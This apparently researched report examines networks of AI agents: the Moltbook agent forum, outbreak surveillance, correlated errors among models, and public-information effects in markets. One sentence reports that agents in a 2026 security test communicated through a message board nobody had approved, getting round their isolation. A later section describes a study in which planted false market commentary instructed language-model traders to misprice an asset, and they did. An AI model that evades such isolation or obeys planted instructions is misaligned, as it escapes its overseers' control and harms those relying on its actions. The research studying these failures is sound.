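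A coordinator needs the same number of connections as a board, but it selects what each agent receives. It can send the crane report to the insurer's agent and the repair time to the car maker's agent, and it can drop duplicates. However, it has to process every message, and whoever controls it controls what the others learn. With a board, each agent has to select what it needs from the posted messages, so the board reduces the number of connections but not the amount of reading. If each of the 1,200 agents posts one message and reads everyone else's, together they read 1,438,800 messages.

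Agents can use any page as a message board, without a protocol, if one can write to it, another can read it, and both know where to look. Examples include the comments under a news story, a shared spreadsheet, a code repository and the reviews in an online shop. The reader doesn't have to be running when the writer posts, and neither needs an agent card. A company that blocks A2A traffic therefore hasn't isolated its agents if they can still edit a page that outsiders can read. In July 2026, agents in a security test communicated through a board that nobody had approved.

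If two agents check such a board only at 30-minute heartbeats, a question and its answer take about half an hour, compared with seconds over an open A2A connection.

### Moltbook, a board for agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there in communities organized by topic. Under its rules, people may only watch.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents joined Moltbook. The site came as an add-on for OpenClaw, with a file instructing the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat routine. The agent registered with a single request, and its owner confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. After that, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it, checking the feed and possibly commenting or posting.

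Moltbook partly coordinated the agents through the checklist, since anyone who could edit it could change what they did at their next heartbeat. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the site's instructions in 40 days and traced the main swings in activity to them. Daily posts fell by half when the site redesigned the checklist at the start of March. Limits the site enforced took effect immediately, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until the site made it a step in the checklist.

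The researchers collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from those 40 days. Of the agents that posted, 91.4% never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. The median post received its first comment after 55 seconds, but this speed may reflect the number of agents checking the feed on timers rather than their attentiveness. If 22 agents each check the feed every 30 minutes, starting at random times, and comment on whatever is new, the median wait is about 55 seconds.

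Moltbook also seems to have carried little news. More than 80% of the links that agents shared led to the platform's own infrastructure. The agents ran on a regular timer, but it prompted them to check one another's posts instead of sources about world events.

Other researchers found more signs of social life. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and found several statistical patterns familiar from human forums, including very uneven activity and attention that fades with time. These patterns are weak evidence of social life, because a feed's ranking of posts can produce them even when agents have no relationships with one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and reports that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of particular communities. These findings are harder to reconcile with those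 of Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that most communities covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. However, a community can have a distinct style while covering the same topics as others, and *MoltNet* also found little real dialogue.

### How much people steered the agents

Moltbook became famous in its first week for posts in which agents seemed to declare themselves conscious, found a religion and turn against humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, investigated whether agents had written such posts without prompting. An agent that follows a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured the regularity of each account with the coefficient of variation:

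CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

Li treated accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced came from a clearly autonomous agent.

The measure may understate autonomy. An agent that wakes at exact intervals but posts at random on only one in ten occasions would have a CoV of √(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.95, just short of the human-influenced range, although nobody prompted it. A few days offline could move it into that range. The measure can also overstate autonomy, because a person can schedule an advertisement to go out every four hours.

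Li found some independent support for this interpretation when a security breach closed the site for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, compared with 36.9% overall. Strictly, though, this shows which owners were paying attention, not who wrote the posts.

People can also steer agents without prompting each post. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, placed thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week and varied their settings. Two of the agents ran on the same model but had different personality files. The one told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per contribution, and the one with an explanatory personality averaged 261. The experiment had only one agent for each personality, but a gap this large is unlikely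 to be chance. A timer woke both agents, so an observer could not tell from the regularity of their posts how much the person who wrote their files had influenced them.

Moltbook's accounts also didn't reliably show who was posting. Li recounts that researchers at the security company Wiz traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per account. The site's database was open to the public, and TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that anyone could take an agent's access key from it and impersonate that agent. The site fixed the fault and replaced the keys. It also has a "reverse captcha", a puzzle meant to admit only machines, but a person can have a program solve it and then post whatever they like.

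### Moltbook after the excitement

Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, according to the Associated Press article *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). Moltbook was still running on 1 October, when the Brazilian magazine Exame sampled 24,538 posts from the site's whole history.

Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, whereas the ten most active accounts in the viral phase wrote 6%. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post every 30 minutes. Posts about consciousness became rare, and the share about engineering agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Some of September's most popular posts discussed systems whose replies don't guarantee that a task is finished. A2A's "completed" status doesn't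 guarantee this either. The sharpest changes came from June onwards, and Exame found no basis for attributing them to Meta's purchase.

### Counting agents on the open web

Estimates of agent activity depend heavily on what is counted. In October Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 had a verified human owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 121,000 accounts posted over 40 days early in the year. The registered total is 24 times as large, though the figures come from different months. Post counts give yet another picture, since one account in Exame's sample averaged 410 posts a day.

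Moltbook is meant to admit only agents. An ordinary website receives requests from people, search engines, simple programs and agents, and has to infer which is which. Some agents identify themselves in the label that software attaches to each request. A site can easily count these labels, but anyone can fake them or leave them out. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake, but it identifies only agents whose developers have chosen to use one.

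The site has to judge all other visitors by their behaviour, such as the speed and timing of their requests. An agent that uses an ordinary browser at human speed may pass for its owner, and a simple page-copying program with no AI model can look just like a fast agent. Counting agents by their labels will therefore miss many of them, and counting by speed will mix them with other bots.

Meta's systems reacted to rapid activity in October 2026, when the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement went offline for about 90 minutes. Garbage Day's *Meta just accidentally confirmed it's blocking Claude* quotes Meta's explanation that it had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags at a rate that rose about fourfold in bursts. No Kings objected that it had posted only a few times that day. Both statements could be true, because an agent can read thousands of pages without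 posting anything.

Delta, JP Morgan and Amazon have also tried to block agents, according to Garbage Day. Yet Meta offers MCP connections for its advertising, developer tools and WhatsApp Business, all of which supposedly work with Claude. Requests made through these connections may never be counted as web page visits, so even a perfect method of detecting agents in browsers would miss some of their online activity.

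## What shared monitoring can do for early warning and response

Public health agencies have searched the internet for signs of disease outbreaks since the 1990s, and some have measured how well this works. The evidence on shared monitoring is therefore better for outbreaks than for floods, wars or cyber attacks. In most of the agencies' systems, software collects and sorts reports, and health officers read them. A network of AI agents would have to improve on that arrangement to be worth the extra complexity.

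### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Commission developed Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that gathers news reports, official notices, social media posts and, in some African countries, local radio. Health officers can filter this material by disease, place and language. More than 125 countries use EIOS, according to a WHO announcement in allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks*.

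WHO's Africa office claims that this kind of monitoring has cut the time it takes to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Etien Luc Koua, who manages the work, explains the system in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026). The figures come from the office that runs the system, and they depend heavily on when the count starts. Counting from the first news report gives a much shorter time than counting from the first patient.

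Outside researchers have found longer delays. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) compared alerts from EIOS and a similar system, HealthMap, with official records from 24 countries. Only 22 of 238 outbreaks triggered an alert within two weeks of starting. EIOS eventually detected many more, but in 15 countries the outbreak was typically more than half over by then. The study covered influenza, which returns every year, so journalists may not have reported the first cases.

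EIOS did better with unusual events in South Korea. In *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed five months of their own agency's work. Officers reduced 99,945 items to 425 events that might threaten the country. They noticed eight of these an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. However, WHO checks reports before posting, and local doctors may have known about the cases for weeks. The officers learned of seven other events from WHO's own site. WHO also posted five events that the officers did not count as threats.

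More sources do not necessarily help much. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small and a large selection of sources in EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) at Germany's Robert Koch Institute over two weeks in July 2023. The duty officer screened 1,138 articles from 56 sources, while an evaluator screened 35,546 from more than 1,000. The institute reported 20 threats in that period. The small selection contained 15 of them and the large one 16, and the large one was a median of half a day earlier. At 30 seconds per article, the extra reading would take about 287 hours.

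An AI model could do that reading cheaply, which is a good reason to use one, but it would still produce false alerts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the additional 34,408 articles, someone would have to check about 340 more alerts to find one more threat. The researchers also found that 21 of the 56 regular sources had stopped supplying articles, though EIOS still listed 16 of them as active.

The German and Korean data are from 2023. The EIOS Newsletter reports that a new version with AI functions and additional sources launched in October 2025, so these studies may understate how well the system works now.

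### What pooling several systems adds

A test from 2010 comes closer to measuring the value of linking monitoring systems. In *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013) checked which of 29 bird flu events each of six systems had found before the official announcement. Individual systems found between 9 and 11 events, while the six together found 21, or 72%.

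This is a large improvement, but smaller than it would have been if the systems had missed events independently. Two of them missed 20 events and four missed 18, so independent systems would together have found about

1 − (20/29)² × (18/29)⁴ ≈ 93%.

The shortfall probably reflects shared blind spots. All six searched the internet, and none could find an outbreak that nobody had mentioned there.

Pooling also combined the systems' noise. Of the six systems' 788 signals, 21 (about 3%) were timely first reports of a real event. The most precise single system had a rate of 24%, but it found only nine events. Many of the remaining pooled signals were duplicates or late reports rather than false alarms, and software could remove some of them before they reached a person.

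Barboza and colleagues searched the records of seven systems with hindsight and found early reports of 27 of the 29 events. On average, the first report came 10.2 days before the official one. An officer at the time would have needed to pick those reports out of all the others, so this average measures how much warning was available rather than how much anyone received.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

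Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for weeks before WHO received an alert, although 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region use EIOS. *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (Bos, 2026) cites a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened people in the Mongbwalu area since 30 March. WHO was told of an unknown illness there 36 days later, on 5 May, and laboratory tests confirmed Ebola on 15 May. WHO later concluded that the outbreak had probably begun "several months ago" (Swissinfo, *WHO says Ebola outbreak likely began months ago*).

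AllAfrica's *Ebola* explains why the diagnosis took so long. Residents thought the illness had a mystical cause, and nobody alerted the health authorities. The commonly used rapid test detects the Zaire strain of Ebola but not the Bundibugyo strain that was spreading, so the first samples came back negative. Two samples collected on 3 and 7 May did not reach the national laboratory in Kinshasa until 14 May, in small quantities and after a break in refrigeration.

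An agent that followed local radio or community messages might have noticed talk of the deaths even if residents did not regard them as a medical matter. An agent with access to both the symptoms and the local laboratory's test results could have pointed out that a negative result for one strain did not rule out another. But an agent can do this only if somebody has recorded the deaths and given it access to the record.

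Monitoring systems in general seem to be weak at detecting rare diseases. Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, combined results from 34 studies and estimated that monitoring systems detected 91% of outbreaks overall but only 30% of Ebola outbreaks. These averages mix telephone helplines, hospital records and village volunteers, so they are a poor guide to any particular system, but they suggest that success with familiar diseases won't carry over to Ebola. More local informants also bring more false alarms. In one of the studies, from Sierra Leone, only 5.6% of community alerts turned out to be Ebola.

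*How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports that WHO's Africa office had announced an AI-driven early-warning system in March. The system includes a chatbot that lets health officials ask questions about the data in plain language. The announcement doesn't show that anyone was using the system in Mongbwalu that month, so the outbreak is weak evidence about how well it works.

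### Floods, fires, wars and cyber attacks

River floods are easier to forecast than outbreaks, because water takes hours or days to travel downstream and gauges can measure it on the way. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that their AI model predicted extreme floods on rivers without gauges up to five days ahead, about as reliably as the leading global system estimated them on the same day. They were testing their own company's model, but they compared its forecasts with measured river flows. The model needs several streams of data but no other AI agents. Flash floods leave much less time, because the damage may come an hour after the rain.

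How quickly a wildfire is detected often depends on the satellite. Some weather satellites photograph the same hillside every few minutes but can miss a small fire. Satellites in lower orbits capture more detail but pass over only a few times a day. Either kind can register a hot factory roof as a fire, so a camera on a nearby hill is a useful check. The linked wildfire agents described in *Capability Internet* are still a proposal.

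War is harder to predict. ViEWS, a forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, estimates future deaths from armed conflict using records of past violence and political and economic data. Past violence is a good guide to where fighting will continue, but it doesn't help much in predicting where a new war will start. False alarms are also hard to count, because a warning that leads to successful mediation will look mistaken afterwards.

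Some of the best evidence of a coming war is secret. In late 2021, the United States warned its allies that Russia might invade Ukraine, about three months before it did. Agents that read the open web would not have had the intelligence behind that warning, which several governments did not believe. A more modest use of conflict monitoring is to protect people who already work in dangerous places. For example, armed groups may threaten the health workers who trace the contacts of Ebola patients. Akwagyiram quotes Richard Hatchett, who heads a coalition that funds vaccines, as saying that AI tools now compare the locations of Ebola cases with those of conflict areas.

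Cyber defence is the strongest case for direct links. When security software finds a malicious file, it can compute the file's digital fingerprint and send that to other organisations, whose software then blocks the same file. Suppose an attacker sends the file to 500 companies, one a minute. If the first company shares the fingerprint after five minutes, more than 490 can start blocking the file before it reaches them. No human reader could pass on the warning that quickly. The attacker can change the file slightly for each target, which changes the fingerprint, so defenders also share information about how an attack behaves.

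These networks depend on their members to share information. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal agency stopped taking part. Companies can also use one another's reports without contributing their own, a free-rider problem that Heylighen raised about the global brain.

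Automatic defence can also do harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update meant to help detect new attacks, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### When the agents need a link

One good monitoring service can provide many of these benefits on its own. A single model can read news in dozens of languages, so language coverage alone is not a reason to connect many agents. Connecting the service to another agent is useful when that agent has information the service can't obtain, or can act on a warning where the service can't.

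In the German evaluation, adding more than 34,000 public articles revealed one more threat, whereas four of the 20 threats came from restricted official channels that EIOS did not cover. An agent at a clinic or laboratory could also contribute facts that are not on the open web. It would have to protect patients' privacy, and a hospital may reasonably refuse to connect it.

| Use | What one service with human readers can do | What a link between agents could add | Is the link needed? |
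|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreaks | Find unusual events in public sources | Findings from clinics and laboratories | Not for public reports, but useful for private records |
| Floods and fires | Forecast the flood or detect the fire | Local observations and quick changes to transport | Mostly for the response |
| Armed conflict | Track violence and estimate risks | Warnings matched to aid workers' routes | Rarely for the forecast |
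| Cyber attacks | Publish advice about a new threat | Blocking at other companies within seconds | Yes, against fast attacks |

Cross-checking falls somewhere in between. As the earlier base-rate calculation showed, a second check helps if it draws on different evidence, but a single service that uses both a satellite and a hillside camera gets this benefit without a second agent.

### Proposals to monitor the planet and adjust its rules

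The World Economic Forum's *What is planetary intelligence* describes a proposal to extend monitoring to almost anything visible from space. A model would predict what satellite images should show and raise an alert when the actual images differ. For example, it would learn the usual snowpack in Spain's Sierra Nevada and the usual shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. It would then predict the consequences of a change, such as which communities a wildfire will reach next.

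Parts of this already exist. The company Planet photographs Earth's whole land surface daily and has about 3,500 images of each place, and some satellites can now analyse images in orbit. The planetary model is still a proposal, and the essay presents no test of one. The Forum published the essay as the author's own view.

False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. The earth's land covers about 149 million square kilometres. A model that checked each square kilometre once a day and raised a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks would raise about 1,490 false alarms daily. The model could also miss slow changes. If it constantly updates its expectations, the water level of a reservoir that falls by a centimetre a day will never differ much from the forecast, even as the reservoir runs dry. Developers could compare the water level with its long-term average as well, but they would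 have to decide how much change is normal in a warming climate.

Satellites also cannot detect the rumours and misleading laboratory results that mattered in Mongbwalu. And the planetary model may not need many agents, even though it would need many sensors, because one organisation could run it and publish the alerts, with people on the ground to check them.

Another proposal would let governments change rules as data arrives. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes "The Agentic State", a report by a group led by Estonia's former chief information officer, Luukas Ilves. Under the report's proposal, lawmakers would set a goal, such as a target for air quality, and agents would continuously turn that goal into detailed regulations. The article calls the idea highly speculative.

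A simple version already exists in cities that lower speed limits when pollution passes a fixed level. People wrote that rule in advance, so a driver can look it up and a court can review it. Under the proposal, agents would write the rule themselves and might change it the next day. A lorry's route could become illegal during the trip. The agents would also need to work out whether the air had improved because of their rule or because the wind had changed.

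The same article describes a more cautious idea from *Rewiring Democracy*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. Agents would monitor an industry for signs of rule-breaking and tell human inspectors where to look. Inspectors already have to choose which factories to visit, so even a fairly inaccurate system could help if it chose better than they do now. However, companies could use their own agents to find loopholes, so the inspectors might gain little.

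### When a warning does not lead to action

The main objection to shared monitoring is that governments often fail to act on warnings they already have. On the morning of 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for parts of the Valencia region. The regional government sent an alert to residents' phones only after eight in the evening, when floodwater had already filled streets. More than 200 people died. A forecast an hour earlier would have made little difference if officials had taken as long to pass it on.

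In the Ebola outbreak, the alert came late and the response also struggled afterwards. Nigeria Health Watch's *The Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Shows Why Preparedness Cannot Wait* reports that early in the response, health workers in the city of Bunia were following only 11% of the known contacts of confirmed patients. There was no vaccine for the strain. By 6 October the country had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 372 most recent deaths, 264 occurred outside treatment centres, which WHO regards as a sign of continuing delays in identifying patients and getting them to care.

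Even well-equipped institutions lose time after detection. At the Robert Koch Institute, a median of two days passed between when a threat appeared in the monitored sources and when the institute included it in a report. That is four times as long as the half-day gained from the additional sources. Only two of the institute's six officers agreed that the threats they found through EIOS led to public health action. The officers disagreed about what counted as action, since some thought informing the right people was enough.

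Supporters of agents can reply that some of these delays are administrative and that agents could shorten them. The German officers found EIOS least helpful for writing and documenting reports, which language models do quickly. In Congo, a phone-based system already sorts alerts from different sources, and laboratory results enter a shared database that regional and national teams can see the same day. An agent connected to these systems could detect that a sample had not moved for two days, request transport and reserve a slot at the laboratory in Kinshasa. It could also remind health workers which contacts they had not yet visited.

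This is a good argument for letting agents take steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as booking a courier. Closing a border or sealing off a town is different, because a false alarm could cut people off from food and work. WHO wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours. Faster paperwork would help, but somebody still has to take blood from a frightened patient and drive the sample through an area where armed groups operate.

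An international network of agents would also be limited by its lack of authority to act. When the US Secretary of State accused WHO of identifying the outbreak too slowly, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that WHO supports its member states and does not replace them. Similarly, the network could warn the Congolese government within minutes that a funeral was likely to spread the disease, but the government would have to decide whether to restrict the funeral, and the family would have to cooperate.

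## How shared information makes many systems act alike

A government may take days to act on a warning, but an agent with permission to spend money can act within seconds. If a million agents receive the same news, they may all do the same thing at once without communicating with each other. This can happen because they run on the same model and interpret the news alike, because they rely on the same source, or because each tries to do what it expects the others to do.

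### Why shared errors don't cancel out

Suppose a thousand agents each estimate how long the port's cranes will take to repair. If their errors are independent, the high estimates largely offset the low ones, and the average is very accurate. But if all the agents rely on a press release that leaves out the damage to the crane rails, most estimates will be too low, and averaging them won't correct the error.

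When each of n estimates has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

This comes from adding the n variances to the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing the total by n². The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second stays the same. For n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.001 if ρ = 0 and about 0.30 if ρ = 0.3. In the second case, averaging about three independent estimates would be as accurate as averaging all 1,000. In general, the average of n agents' estimates is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and for a positive ρ this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

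| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 agents | Worth of 100 agents | Worth of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 agents to 1,000 adds less than one independent agent's worth of information.

### How similar the models' errors are

Companies train their models separately, but the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company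 tended to share more errors. So did pairs of highly accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

Shared errors make one model less useful for checking another. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the markers overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer they would have given themselves. The researchers also simulated employers that ranked applicants with randomly chosen models and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Part of this difference is legitimate because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with every employer.

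Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66–70% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). Copies that answered separately had similar correlations, so being able to see the market price before betting doesn't explain the result.

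Some of this similarity comes from preference optimisation, a training stage in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this stage. In the larger version, accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, but the correlation between copies also rose from 0.47 to 0.75, which made the copies less useful to one another. The test questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations.

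Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Three forecasters with that correlation are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so an event nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if neither had copied the other or misunderstood anything. The three models are also old now.

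People who consult the same models could become more alike too. Spiro looked for this in people's forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than a general movement towards the truth would explain. The test was weak, with only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

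### Shared mistakes or hard questions

Model monoculture is wide reliance on one model or a few similar ones, so that errors coincide. It is hard to measure because even unrelated models tend to fail on the same hard questions and succeed on the same easy ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data from both of Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative.

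This is not conclusive, because researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models are similar, a mistake they share makes the question look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone. The correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison.

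The reason many agents make the same mistake affects the remedy more than the danger. If the agents all misjudge the repair time, the freight company books the wrong number of lorries, whether the cause was shared training or a lack of information about the damage. A different model could help if the cause was shared training, but if the agents lacked information, someone needs to inspect the cranes.

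### Why agents may give public news too much weight

The harbour authority's closure notice is a public signal, meaning information that all agents receive and that each can expect the others to have received. The notice helps a trader who owns shares in the port's operator to estimate the damage and to predict what other traders will pay for the shares. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared this kind of prediction to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers choose.

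Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each agent chooses a number and wants it to be close both to the true state of the world and to the other agents' numbers. The coordination motive r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others. Every agent receives the same public signal y and a private signal x of its own. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, written α for the public signal and β for the private ones. In equilibrium, each agent chooses

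a = [αy + (1 − r)βx] / [α + (1 − r)β].

If the two signals are equally precise and r = 0, the agent gives each a weight of 0.50. With r = 0.8, the weight on the public signal rises to 1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83. Suppose the authority's notice says that the repair will take six days, and an engineer privately tells one trader that it will take ten. The trader's best estimate is eight days, but it acts as if the repair will take about 6.7, because the other traders have seen the notice and haven't heard from the engineer.

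Each agent is behaving sensibly, but the group can suffer. Matching the others is a contest in which one agent's gain is another's loss, so the group's total welfare depends only on how close the agents' numbers are to the truth. The average squared distance from the truth is

[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]².

With β = 1 and no public signal, this distance is 1. Adding a weak public signal with α = 0.1 raises it to about 1.56 when r = 0.8, so the agents do worse with more information. The new signal should get a weight of about 9%, but each agent gives it 33% because it expects the others to follow it. An error in the public signal pushes every agent in the same direction, unlike errors in the private signals, which differ from agent to agent.

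The economist Lars Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that this harm requires unusual conditions. When r = 0.8, making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if it is less than 12% as precise as the private signals. This threshold never exceeds 12.5%, whatever the value of r. With equally precise signals and r = 0.8, the average squared distance is about 0.72, which is lower than with no public signal. Svensson concluded that central banks should share what they know, since their information is unlikely to be so much worse than a single trader's.

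In their response, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but noted that a public signal can still need high precision to be better than none. Its precision must exceed (2r − 1) times that of the private signals, which is 60% of their precision at r = 0.8 and 90% at r = 0.95. They also showed that a more precise public signal can do harm if it shares errors with the private ones.

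Svensson's argument works well for a central bank and probably for a harbour authority, but less well for an anonymous post that reaches every agent in the same minute. Such a post may be far less reliable than the car maker's own stock list. The model also assumes that agents know how precise each signal is. An agent that mistakes a rumour for an official notice will give it too much weight even if it has no reason to match what the others do.

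The model does not apply to every market. Freight companies that need lorries prefer ports that the others avoid, so they have a reason to act differently. Morris and Shin show that agents in this position give too much weight to their private information instead. Overreaction to public news is more likely where agents gain by acting alike, as share traders often do.

### A simulated market of language models

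*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests how shared behaviour affects a market. It divides each trade into two parts. The corrective part depends on the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The other part reflects everything else, such as recent price trends or analysts' opinions. This second part largely cancels out if it is independent across traders, but if it is correlated, it leaves an error of ρσ² however many traders there are, as in the formula for averages.

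In the first experiment, seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers averaged five responses per model and scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and measured how similar the remainders were between models. The remainders were more alike for pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Together, the two factors explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the test. Averaging the models' decisions could reduce the variance of the remainders from 0.021 to no less than 0.010.

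This evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they are not independent. The remainders can also include sensible reactions, for example to an analyst's view. More capable models may therefore have responded more alike because they used the same useful information.

The second experiment was a market with a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. The traders were copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), mixed with simple programs that traded at random. After each round, the price changed by

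δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders,

where δ sets how strongly orders move the price. The models could see a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

With this information, the models kept the price closer to the true value as their share of the traders rose. Acting alike helped here because the models were mostly right. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between the price and the true value was about 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini also corrected errors most aggressively and Sonnet least, but three models are too few to establish that more aggressive correction narrows the gap.

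In the third experiment, all the models also read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In one version, the comments were ordinary and conflicted with each other, and the models still did better than the random traders. In the other, every comment claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. When the displayed value rose to 120 and the price was still 100, an agent that believed the comments would estimate the true value at about 92 to 96 and sell.

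With the false commentary, the average gap grew as the models' share rose. When models made up the whole market, the gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 68% of the Gemini model's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three under the ordinary commentary. Sonnet, the most capable model, did worst, as the paper's title suggests, but with only three models the ranking could easily be due to chance.

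The experiment shows that a shared falsehood can turn a helpful group of traders into a harmful one, but not how likely this is in a real market. Ross and colleagues simulated only one asset, and they acknowledge that real traders adapt and that institutions limit what traders can do. The false comments were unanimous and never stopped, and they included an instruction as well as a claim. Each market used only one language model, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of models would have done better.

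Other research on AI traders does little to fill this gap. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies and found 80 that tested an agent's trades in a simulation, on past data or in a live market. Tests on past data usually assume that the agent's orders don't change prices. This may be reasonable for one small trader, but it leaves out the effect on prices when a million agents place the same order.

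### The false report of April 2013

A false public message moved a market long before language models could trade. At 1.07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that the president was injured. According to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes, by which time users had shared the message about 4,000 times.

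By then share prices had plunged and recovered. The fall took three minutes and briefly cut the value of the companies in the S&P 500 index by $136.5 billion, according to Reuters data in Daily Maverick (2013). Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped 143.5 points, or 0.98%. The U.S. Department of Justice later charged members of a hacking group called the Syrian Electronic Army over a series of attacks that included the false message.

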